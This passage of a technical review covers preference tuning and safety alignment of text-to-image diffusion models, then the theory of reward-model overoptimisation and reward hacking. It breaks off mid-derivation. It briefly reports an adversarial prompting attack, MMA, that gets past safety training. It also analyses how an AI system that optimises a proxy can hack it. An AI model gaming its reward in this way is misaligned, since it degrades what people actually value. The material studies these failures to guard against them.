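Their remedy, MCDPO, tells the generator how each objective came out. For images $x^w$ and $x^l$, let $\gamma_i$ be 1 if $x^w$ scores higher on objective $i$, −1 if it scores lower and 0 if they tie. Ordinary DPO treats the lead of $x^w$ as a weighted sum of score differences, and MCDPO multiplies each difference by its $\gamma_i$:

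$$\sum_i w_i\big(r_i(x^w)-r_i(x^l)\big) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\big(r_i(x^w)-r_i(x^l)\big)$$

If the winner leads by 1.2 on beauty and trails by 0.35 on match, with weights of 1 and 2, the first sum is $1.2-0.7=0.5$ and the second is $1.2+0.7=1.9$. The generator receives the outcomes as words, such as "win lose", alongside the prompt. It learns to make the more beautiful image more probable under "win lose" and the more accurate one more probable under "lose win". Training uses every pair in both directions, so this loss doesn't depend on which image won overall.

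To generate an image, the user can ask for "win win", meaning a win on each objective. At each denoising step, the generator makes one prediction for winning and one for losing, and the sampler moves away from the losing prediction. During training, the program also marks randomly chosen objectives as ties, which keeps an easy objective from crowding out a hard one.

Jang and colleagues report better benchmark results than earlier methods with 18% of the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3% for SDXL. MCDPO trained entirely on conflicting pairs also beat ordinary DPO trained on randomly chosen pairs. This suggests that the pairs a strict dominance rule discards contain useful information. But a request to win on both objectives doesn't specify how much beauty to give up when an image can't win on both, so the generator's training still leaves it with some implicit exchange rate.

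### Preferences that run in circles

MCDPO keeps the objectives apart, but sometimes the overall preferences themselves form a cycle. A majority of scorers can produce one, and so can a group of people with different tastes. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can represent it. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, instead treat training as a game between two generators, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The first tries to maximise, and the second to minimise,

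$$J(p_1,p_2) = P(p_1 \succ p_2) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_2\|p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $P(p_1\succ p_2)$ is the probability that a judge prefers an image from $p_1$ to one from $p_2$, and $\tau$ sets the penalty for leaving the reference model. At the Nash equilibrium, neither generator can improve its result by changing. Both then follow the same policy, and without the penalty no rival can beat it more than half of the time.

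Suppose X beats Y in 80% of comparisons, Y beats Z in 70% and Z beats X in 60%. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry scores put X first and the other two level, because X wins 60% of its comparisons overall and they each win 45%. With a weak penalty, DPO would then nearly always make X, and a generator that always made Z would beat it 60% of the time. The Nash equilibrium without a penalty is to make X a third of the time, Y a sixth and Z half. Against this mixture, each image wins exactly 50% of the time:

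$$P(X \text{ wins}) = \tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac12(0.4) = 0.5$$

Finding the equilibrium takes repeated rounds of self-play. The current generator makes pairs of images, a judge picks the winners, and the next version learns from them. For a generator $p$, let $\Delta_p$ be the log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_\theta - \lambda\,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} - (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_{\mathrm{prev}}\big]\Big)$$

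which differs from the DPO loss only in having two generators to stay close to, the original and the previous version, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 setting the balance. At $\lambda = 1$ it is the DPO loss on newly made images.

The loss still has the Bradley–Terry form, so it seems to bring back the assumption that Hu and colleagues wanted to avoid, but the assumption does less damage here because the opponents change. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to pairs from the current generator ranks its images by how often they beat that generator's own output. If the generator makes too many X's, Z wins more often and the next round favours Z. At equilibrium, every image wins half the time, and nothing drives further updates except the pull towards the original generator, though training isn't guaranteed to settle there.

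Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL this way and report consistent improvements over earlier preference methods. These improvements may not come from handling cyclic preferences, because self-play also gives the generator new images to learn from in every round. If the judge is a program that compares images by one fixed score, its preferences can't form a cycle, and the equilibrium without a penalty is to make the highest-scoring image.

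## Safety as one of the objectives

Any of these methods can include safety as another score, alongside beauty and prompt match. But a weighted sum works poorly for safety, because harmful images are rare in ordinary use and one of them can matter more than thousands of slightly prettier pictures.

Suppose tuning adds 0.1 to the beauty score of every image and also raises the share of harmful images from 0.1% to 1%. If a harmful image scores one point lower on safety and safety has a weight of 2, the average total changes by

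$$0.1 - 2\times(0.010-0.001) = +0.082$$

This counts as an improvement under the sum, even though a service that makes a million images a day would now make 10,000 harmful ones instead of 1,000. A safety weight above 11 would reverse the result, but only until training produced a bigger gain in beauty.

Because harmful images are rare, ordinary comparisons also provide few examples to learn from. If one image in 1,000 is harmful, about one random pair in 500 contains a harmful image and a safe one, or 80 pairs in a dataset of 40,000. This may be why Xu and colleagues, who fitted VisionReward's weights to ordinary pairs, got a weight near zero for safety. To teach a generator about harm, researchers need prompts likely to produce harmful images, like the suggestive ones in D3PO's safety experiment, where people labelled the images.

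### A weight, a threshold or a limit

Let $r(c,x)$ be the quality score of image $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $C(c,x)$ be its harm score, which is higher for more harmful images. A weighted sum ranks images by $r - \lambda C$ with a fixed $\lambda$, so an image with any finite harm score can rank above a harmless one if its quality score is high enough.

A threshold rules this out by requiring a minimum level of safety before beauty counts. If only one image in a pair passes, it wins. If both pass, the more beautiful one wins, and if neither does, the safer one wins. In the earlier example, images A, B and C had safety scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.85 removes C however beautiful it is, and B then beats A on beauty. But a threshold of 0.901 would remove B as well, so a tiny classifier error near the threshold can outweigh any difference in beauty.

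A limit applies to the generator's output as a whole. The developer chooses the highest acceptable average cost, $d$, and training looks for the best generator that respects it. The usual way to do this is to make the weight adjustable:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(c,x_0)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(c,x_0)] - d\big)$$

After each batch of images, with measured average cost $\hat C$, the program updates the multiplier:

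$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the cost is 1 for a harmful image and 0 for a safe one, the limit is 1%, $\eta$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is now 2. If 5% of a batch is harmful, $\lambda$ rises to 2.4, and it keeps rising until the generator meets the limit. If the share later falls to 0.2%, $\lambda$ drops by 0.08 per batch and beauty gets more room. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained language models in this way.

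At any point in training, the multiplier acts as an ordinary weight. But the developer specifies how much harm is acceptable, and training adjusts the weight to meet that limit. With a fixed weight, the developer doesn't set the amount of harm directly.

The limit applies to the average over all prompts, though. If 2% of prompts invite harm, a generator could produce harmful images for half of them and still meet a limit of 1%, so risky prompts need their own limit. Rare harm is also hard to measure during training. When one image in 1,000 is harmful, 77% of batches of 256 contain no harmful image, and in those batches the multiplier falls.

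### SC-DPO and LibraAlign-100K

In *Towards NSFW-Free Text-to-Image Generation via Safety-Constraint Direct Preference Optimization*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2025) build safety into preference pairs. NSFW ("not safe for work") refers to sexual, violent or otherwise unsuitable material. They first called the method SC-DPO and trained it on 10,000 pairs. In a later version, they renamed it T2I-SPO and introduced a larger dataset, LibraAlign-100K. Despite the word "constraint" in the title, both versions use a fixed weight and set no limit on harm.

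For the first dataset, GPT-4 picked out user prompts with harmful content, and SDXL made an image for each. GPT-4 then replaced the harmful part of the prompt with something mild, and SDXL repainted the image to match, so the two images share a layout and most of their content. If the safe image were made from scratch, the pair would also differ in composition, colour and setting, and the generator could learn from any of those differences. Ruan and colleagues made 7,000 such pairs and added 3,000 pairs of safe images from Pick-a-Pic so that training would also cover ordinary preferences.

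For LibraAlign-100K, GPT-4o labelled the relative harmfulness of images. These labels train a safety cost model, an existing image encoder with a small trainable layer on top. Its main loss pushes the cost of a harmful image above that of a safer one. A second loss, cost anchoring, keeps the costs of safe images close together.

The anchoring matters because of how the method chooses winners. It gives each image the total

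$$R_\lambda = \text{PickScore} - \lambda\, C, \qquad \lambda = 0.15$$

and marks the image with the higher total as preferred. Suppose two harmless landscapes had costs of −8 and −2. If labelling uses the same scales as the published results, the gap would count for 0.9 points of PickScore, often enough to override which landscape people would like more. With anchoring, harmless images have nearly equal costs and PickScore decides. A harmful image at 2 and a safe one at −8 differ by 1.5 points of PickScore, so the safe one usually wins. The method thus behaves somewhat like a threshold, but a harmful image that is pretty enough can still come out ahead.

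Training then applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to the relabelled pairs. When the loss on a pair stops falling, the program adds altered copies of that pair's images, for example with changed colours or sharpness.

Ruan and colleagues tried three values of the weight $\lambda$ in the earlier version. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 cut the share of unsafe images on a broad set of harmful prompts from 26.0% to 22.1%, and the CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell by only 0.08. Raising it again to 0.25 cut the share only to 21.5% and lowered the CLIP score by another 0.49. Choosing 0.15 is sensible if the aim is a good trade-off, but none of the three weights is enough for a developer who needs the share below 10%.

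### What the safety results measure

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts that ask for sexual content. SLD steers each image away from unsafe concepts during generation, RECE edits the generator's weights to remove a concept, and AlignGuard uses a DPO loss on safety alone. Separate classifiers measure the share of unsafe images.

| Generator | Unsafe images | Safety cost | PickScore | UAScore |
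|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 57.1% | 0.50 | 19.77 | 0.328 |
| SLD, strong setting | 36.4% | −7.26 | 19.28 | 0.718 |
| AlignGuard | 19.8% | −7.08 | 18.86 | 0.689 |
| RECE | 13.7% | −6.96 | 18.43 | 0.640 |
| T2I-SPO | 13.7% | −7.47 | 19.14 | 0.725 |

T2I-SPO matches RECE on safety and keeps a higher PickScore. On I2P-Sexual, another set of sexual prompts, it reduced the share of unsafe images from 31.9% to 4.4%. The first column is better evidence than the other three because the classifiers weren't used to label the training pairs, while PickScore and the cost model both helped choose the winners.

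UAScore is Ruan and colleagues' proposal for a single grade that combines quality and safety:

$$\text{UAScore} = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\text{PickScore} - 19.31) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-2.62 - C)$$

The grading has the same problem as the weighted sum. The safety half is already 0.97 at a cost of −6 and can hardly rise, so most of the differences in grade among tuned generators come from PickScore. SLD makes more than twice as many unsafe images as RECE yet gets a much better grade. SLD's published grade also looks like a misprint, because the formula reproduces the other grades in the table but gives 0.741 for SLD's averages. A grade of 0.741 would place SLD above T2I-SPO, even though SLD fails on more than a third of prompts.

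On a benchmark covering seven kinds of harm, 13.2% of AlignGuard's images were unsafe, compared with 17.1% of T2I-SPO's. Ruan and colleagues cite T2I-SPO's lower average safety cost as evidence that its remaining failures are milder. They may be right, but that evidence comes from the cost model they trained their generator to satisfy.

Averages over kinds of harm can also hide an increase in one of them. In the earlier version, the share of unsafe images fell from 54.1% to 14.6% for sexual prompts and from 41.9% to 11.3% for shocking ones, but rose from 10.2% to 19.8% for prompts about illegal activity. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their training data contained too few examples of illegal content. The three rival methods in that table also did worse than the untuned generator on illegal-activity prompts, so the untuned figure may be unusually low.

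Even a count of exposed body parts implicitly weights them. On the sexual prompts in the table above, the detector NudeNet found 303 exposed parts in T2I-SPO's images and 470 in AlignGuard's, but these totals give feet and armpits the same weight as genitals. Counting only breasts, genitals and buttocks reverses the order, with 68 for T2I-SPO and 37 for AlignGuard.

The two versions of the paper describe different training datasets but report identical figures for preference scores and for unsafe images on the sexual prompts, so these results can't show what the larger dataset added. The main text reports no human check of GPT-4o's labels. Prompts written to get around safety training remain a problem, since one such attack, MMA, still produced unsafe images 30.2% of the time.

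### Removing the harmlessness labels

Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, tested more directly whether safety labels have any effect by removing them from VisionPrefer, a dataset of 1.2 million preference choices made by GPT-4 Vision. GPT-4 Vision rated each image from 1 to 5 on prompt match, beauty, fidelity (freedom from distortions) and harmlessness. Wu and colleagues averaged the four ratings, ranked the images for each prompt by the average, and trained a reward model, VP-Score, on the rankings.

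After being tuned with VP-Score, Stable Diffusion 1.5 made 1,000 images from the unsafe prompts that Yang and colleagues had used for D3PO. A detector flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe. It flagged 20.2% when the reward model was trained without the safety rating, on the other three alone. For generators tuned on HPSv2 and PickScore, which learned from human choices with no separate safety rating, it flagged 21.1% and 22.3%.

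The near match between 20.2% and the rates for the human-trained scorers suggests that general preference data, whether from people or a language model, does little to discourage unsafe images unless the raters are asked about safety. The size of the effect is less certain. The 1,000 images are far from independent because Yang and colleagues' set had only 14 prompts, and the detector, which came with a standard image-generation library, mainly covers sexual content.

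The labels' effect is perhaps surprising, since most images in VisionPrefer got the top rating for harmlessness and Wu and colleagues had filtered out prompts likely to produce unsafe ones. A plain average of the ratings doesn't protect against harm. If the last rating is for harmlessness, an image rated 5, 5, 5 and 1 averages 4.0 and beats a harmless one rated 3, 4, 3 and 5, which averages 3.75. *LLaVA-Reward* (2025), a reward model built on a language model that accepts images, evaluates safety separately, so a developer could apply a threshold to it.

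### How well classifiers recognise harm

All of these treatments depend on a program that can distinguish harmful images from safe ones. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such programs on about 10,000 images that the researchers had labelled. About half of the images came from the web and the rest from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The researchers used the 11 categories of unsafe content in OpenAI's policy for its image generator.

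Their measure, the F1 score, combines the two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the unsafe images that the classifier catches, $FP$ the safe images that it flags and $FN$ the unsafe images that it misses. A perfect classifier scores 1. The table compares Q16, a small classifier built on CLIP, with two language models that accept images.

| Category | Q16 | LLaVA | GPT-4V |
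|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.210 | 0.423 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.550 | 0.738 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.800 | 0.839 |
| Sexual | not covered | 0.780 | 0.847 |

Sexual and shocking images are fairly easy to detect, but hateful ones are hard. In the hate category, Q16 missed 30.6% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the safe ones. GPT-4V missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. Both missed 58 hateful images, including a tattooed swastika and a well-known antisemitic caricature.

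These error rates imply how often a classifier would correctly order a preference pair of one hateful and one safe image, if its errors on the two are independent. Q16 would flag only the hateful image in 58% of such pairs, only the safe one in 5%, and both or neither in the remaining 37%. GPT-4V would order 49% correctly and 6% wrongly. A yes-or-no classifier therefore seldom reverses a pair, but it often gives both images the same label, so the order of a large share of pairs depends on beauty when it should depend on safety.

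When harmful images are rare, false alarms outnumber correct detections. If 100 images in 10,000 are hateful, Q16 would catch 69 and also flag about 1,640 safe ones. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary pictures, because Qu and colleagues found their images by searching for unsafe terms, so even the safe ones tend to look suspicious. Still, a generator trained against such a classifier could learn to avoid a lot of harmless material.

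Classifiers trained on photographs did worse on AI-generated images. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion scored 0.833 on web images and 0.727 on AI-generated ones, while a classifier trained on AI-generated images scored 0.692 and 0.815. Artistic style was one cause. When Qu and colleagues repainted unsafe photographs in the style of an oil painting, detection generally fell as the style grew stronger. This matters for combined objectives because when Black and colleagues trained a generator for predicted beauty, it moved towards artistic drawings, in which these classifiers are more likely to miss harm.

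The language models in this test are now old, and newer ones may well do better. GPT-4V also took about 50 minutes and cost about $20 for 1,000 images, and its overall F1 score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording of the instructions. Researchers still use the small classifiers, however. Papers from 2025 and 2026 report safety figures from NudeNet, whose F1 score on sexual images was only 0.624.

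### Does quality survive?

Ruan and colleagues say that T2I-SPO improves safety without giving up quality. On ordinary prompts from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward rose from 0.161 to 0.282 and PickScore barely changed, from 20.5 to 20.4. AlignGuard, which trains on safety alone, lowered ImageReward to −0.106. Including ordinary preferences in training seems to help, but T2I-SPO's CLIP score fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points on all three sets of ordinary prompts.

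Such small drops may matter more than they appear to. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested safety methods on TIFA, a benchmark that turns each prompt into questions, such as how many dogs there are or what colour the vase is. A language model answers the questions from the image, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID compares generated images with real ones, and lower is better. The last column is the average share of unsafe images over four kinds of attack and one set of openly sexual prompts.

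| Generator | FID | CLIP score | TIFA | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.23 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| DES | 16.23 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| SAGE | 15.93 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2% |

DES, which retrains the part of the generator that processes the prompt, is the clearest case. Its FID improved, so by that measure it became both safer and better. But its TIFA score fell by 4.7 points overall and by 13 points on questions about food, which are unrelated to the sexual content it was meant to suppress. Its GenEval score also fell, from 60.8 to 56.7.

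Yousaf and colleagues criticize both FID and the CLIP score, but their results support the criticism of FID more strongly. DES ranks second of their ten generators by FID but fifth by TIFA. The CLIP score puts all ten in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. However, a one-point drop in the CLIP score can go with a loss of almost five points on TIFA, and a reader who doesn't know this would think the drop negligible.

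They trace the loss to the lists of numbers that represent prompts inside the generator. Safety training pulls unsafe prompts towards safe ones, and harmless prompts get pulled closer together as well. If $z_i$ is the list for prompt $i$ and $\bar z$ the average over $B$ prompts, the spread is

$$S = \frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\|z_i-\bar z\|^2$$

DES reduced the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to 72%. When "three golden retrievers" and "two golden retrievers" lie closer together, the image generator has less information to distinguish them. Within DES, the question categories whose prompts kept the smallest share of their spread lost the most accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86 between spread kept and accuracy lost.

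A correlation over 11 categories is weak evidence on its own, but Yousaf and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the loss. Their method, SAGE, adds two terms to the DES loss. The first penalises any loss of spread, and the second preserves which prompts are close to which. The first term alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, which is good evidence that the shrinkage caused part of the damage. The second alone raised it to 76.0, higher than the full method, but let through slightly more unsafe images (1.7% against 1.2%). The trade-off between safety and quality became much smaller but did not disappear.

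The main comparison doesn't include generators tuned on preference pairs. T2I-SPO may avoid the problem, since its training pairs include harmless prompts and a quality score. The published evidence can't show whether it does, because PickScore, ImageReward and the CLIP score each give one overall grade and may miss a wrong count or colour.

### Whose idea of harm?

A single safety score also assumes that there is one right answer about what is harmful. The three people who labelled UnsafeBench were all authors of the paper and worked from the same written definitions, yet their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

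$$\kappa = \frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. Estimating $P_e$ from the final shares of "safe", "unsafe" and "not applicable" labels gives about 0.37, so two annotators agreed on roughly two images in three. Some of a classifier's apparent errors are therefore cases on which people disagree too. The categories themselves reflect a company's policy, which lists political content and spam along with violence and self-harm.

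Some of this disagreement is systematic. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset in which many raters from different demographic groups judge the same generated images, and finds that perceptions of harm differ between groups. A majority label hides these differences. Suppose 20% of a large group and 70% of a smaller one find an image harmful, and the large group supplies four out of five raters. Only 30% of all raters object, so the image is labeled safe even though most of the smaller group find it harmful. Members of the smaller group may be the better judges if the image mocks them.

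*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) responds by giving the generator a profile of the user, with details such as age and beliefs, so that it can suppress different content for different people. This amounts to giving each user a different cost function or a different limit $d$. The approach suits harms to the viewer, such as images of self-harm shown to someone at risk, but not harms to other people. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely online, and the harm to her didn't depend on the tolerance of the people who made them. A personal setting can reasonably tighten a shared limit on such images, but it shouldn't be able to loosen one.

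## Why a proxy that agrees with people can fail once it is optimised

Developers usually test a scorer on images made before anyone trained a generator to raise its scores. Tuning then moves the generator towards the images that score highest, which may be rare or absent in the test set. A scorer that agrees with people on the test images can therefore still disagree with them on the images that tuning produces.

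In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured this gap with language models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary summaries, the models were about equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted 71.4% of people's choices on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models pretrained from different seeds (pretraining is the general training before a model sees any preferences) each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Each also scored the other's picks markedly lower than the other did. The accuracy test had not shown how much they disagreed about the top candidates.

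### The mild case

Let "human value" mean how much people like an image, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over a generator's ordinary output. Suppose a proxy on the same scale is jointly normal with human value and has a correlation of 0.6 with it. Given two random images, this proxy picks the better one with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin 0.6}{\pi}\approx 0.70$$

which is about how often HPSv2 and PickScore agreed with Pick-a-Pic users.

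If we make 100 images and keep the one with the highest proxy score, that score averages about 2.5, the expected maximum of 100 independent standard normal draws. The image's expected human value is the correlation times the score, or $0.6\times2.5=1.5$. Choosing by human value directly would give an average of about 2.5. The image with the highest proxy score still has above-average human value about 96% of the time.

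Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the same case by writing the proxy as human value $V$ plus independent noise $X$. If both have a mean of zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X=u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{var}(V)}{\mathrm{var}(V)+\mathrm{var}(X)}$$

A correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a noise variance of 1.78, so the expected human value is 0.36 times the score. The highest-scoring of 100 images has a score of 4.2 and a human value of 1.5. The score overstates the improvement almost threefold, but a higher score still means a better image on average. Choosing from 10,000 images would raise the human value to about 2.3. If all proxies behaved this way, optimising them would be inefficient but never harmful.

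### Gains that turn into losses

Optimising against a learned reward model can eventually lower the score it was trained to predict. Since asking people about every output is expensive, Gao and colleagues used a language reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers by always marking the higher-scoring one, just as programs label image pairs. The researchers then trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

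They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n}=d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly it turns into a loss. For best-of-$n$ selection, the peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Choosing the best of 100 corresponds to $d=1.9$, and the best of 60,000 to $d=3.2$. Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing.

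Independent normal noise can't produce a decline, so the proxies must have another flaw. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extrapolation. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then makes answers much longer than people like.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO-type methods, with GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation. All three papers use a model in place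 of people, so their results don't measure any further gap between that model and what people want.

### Rare, very large errors

A proxy can also stop helping if its errors are occasionally enormous. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. If a proxy score is the sum of human value and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score usually comes from a huge error, with human value close to average.

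Suppose human value is standard normal and the independent error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail probability falls roughly as $1/x^3$. The proxy's correlation with human value is then 0.5. The table shows the average human value of images whose score passes a threshold, both for these errors and for normal errors of the same variance.

| Score above | Heavy-tailed error | Normal error |
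|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 7.5 |

The two proxies are hard to tell apart up to a score of 3, which about 4.5% of images exceed. Beyond that, selecting on the heavy-tailed proxy loses nearly all the gain in human value it had produced. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gain goes to zero in the limit when the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of human value.

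They also prove that a KL penalty does not always prevent this. In the example, about one image in a billion scores above 1,000. A generator that made one such image in every 1,000, and otherwise behaved as before, would raise its average score by about 1.5. Its KL divergence would be 0.013, whereas with normal errors the same rise would require a divergence of at least 0.28. Human value would hardly change. The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it does not show that training finds them.

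Kwa and colleagues tested two open language reward models for heavy tails. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous test on random text. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. If 1% of outputs had been the highest-scoring text they found, the average score would have risen by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. Image scorers may differ. The extreme case can't arise with a bounded score such as CLIP's, but it could with ImageReward's.

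A proxy with light-tailed errors can still fail if those errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. Its error averages zero at every level of quality, but with enough selection the top scores all come from the noisy middle. They state that human value then tends to 0. The correct limit appears to be 1, because the better outputs in the middle need a smaller error to reach a high score, but human value still stops rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of error on quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues saw.

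*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where further optimisation is useless, from strong Goodhart, where it is harmful. It shows that the tail of the error, the difference between the proxy and the goal, determines which occurs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. In one of its examples, large errors coincide with poor outcomes, and the goal declines faster when the error's tail is lighter.

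Training only on the order of the scores, as D3PO does, removes part of the danger. A glitch that appears once in 1,000 images can't raise the generator's win rate much, however high it scores. But the glitch still wins every comparison, and selecting the same top share of images by rank gives the same figures as in the table.

### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can measure beauty and prompt match without error and still do harm if people also care about something it doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a world with several attributes, where people want more of each. Resources are limited, so having less of one attribute always makes room for a little more of another. The proxy counts only some of the attributes, and the system optimises it as far as possible.

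The paper's example is a program that recommends online content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can total at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose the program starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, then raises revenue and engagement together.

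| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the exchange is worthwhile, because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to raise. After 5 units each it does harm, and the last 0.1 gain in proxy score lowers total value by almost 2 units. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If that minimum is low enough, and going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, the value to people eventually falls below any chosen level. This is true of every incomplete proxy, even one that omits a single attribute.

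For images, the proxy might include beauty and prompt match but omit correct anatomy and variety. The assumptions may not hold here. Drawing five fingers needn't make a picture uglier, so a generator with room to improve could get better at both beauty and anatomy. A trade-off is more plausible when the generator is near the best it can do, or when a penalty limits how far it can move from the reference model. Many image attributes also have a natural minimum, which limits the loss, though for safety that minimum could mean producing a harmful picture every time.

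The paper offers two remedies. One keeps the omitted attributes fixed while the proxy improves, which is hard if nobody has listed them. The other lets people change the proxy as they go, so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, that would mean switching to diversity and well-being after the third row.

### When a proxy can't be hacked

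*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a completely safe, or "unhackable", proxy as one for which no change in behaviour can raise the proxy's average score while lowering the average true reward.

Optimising a proxy can make images worse even if the proxy ranks every pair of images as people do. Suppose a generator can make three pictures, with human values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. A generator that makes the first and third pictures equally often averages 1.5 on both measures. One that always makes the second averages 1 in human value but 2 on the proxy, so switching to it raises the proxy score while lowering the average human value. With the other two scores fixed, only a proxy score of 1 for the second picture would prevent such reversals for every mix of the first and third.

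Their theorem covers finite environments and all policies that may choose at random. An unhackable proxy must either be constant, and so useless, or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. For a generator that picks from a fixed set of images, this means

$$\text{proxy} = a\times\text{human value}+b,\qquad a>0$$

The proxy therefore needs to get the size of the differences between scores right as well as their order, and comparisons keep only the order. Considering only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or that rarely act at random, doesn't help either, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and every small adjustment to it.

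Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the list of policies is finite. The proxy above would be safe if the developer's only options were to always make the first picture, always make the second, or always make the third. But tuning adjusts probabilities in small steps, so a generator can reach mixtures that aren't on the list.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is "arguably too strict". A proxy is hackable if it ranks one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never reach either. A generator that people would love but the proxy scores poorly also counts against the proxy, though training is unlikely to find it. A hackable proxy may therefore work well in practice, particularly if training stops early.

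### Staying close to the reference model

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. Hacking occurs when this correlation breaks down under optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) formally defines a proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference model. By this standard, the mild case is not hacking, because the chosen images are better than average.

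Laidlaw and colleagues prove that keeping close to the reference model can prevent hacking, and a short calculation shows why. Let $u$ and $v$ be the proxy score and human value, both standardised over the reference model's images, with correlation $\rho$. Measure the tuned generator's distance by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

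If $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the changes in the two averages, then

$$\Delta v\;\ge\;\rho\,\Delta u-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-(\Delta u)^2}$$

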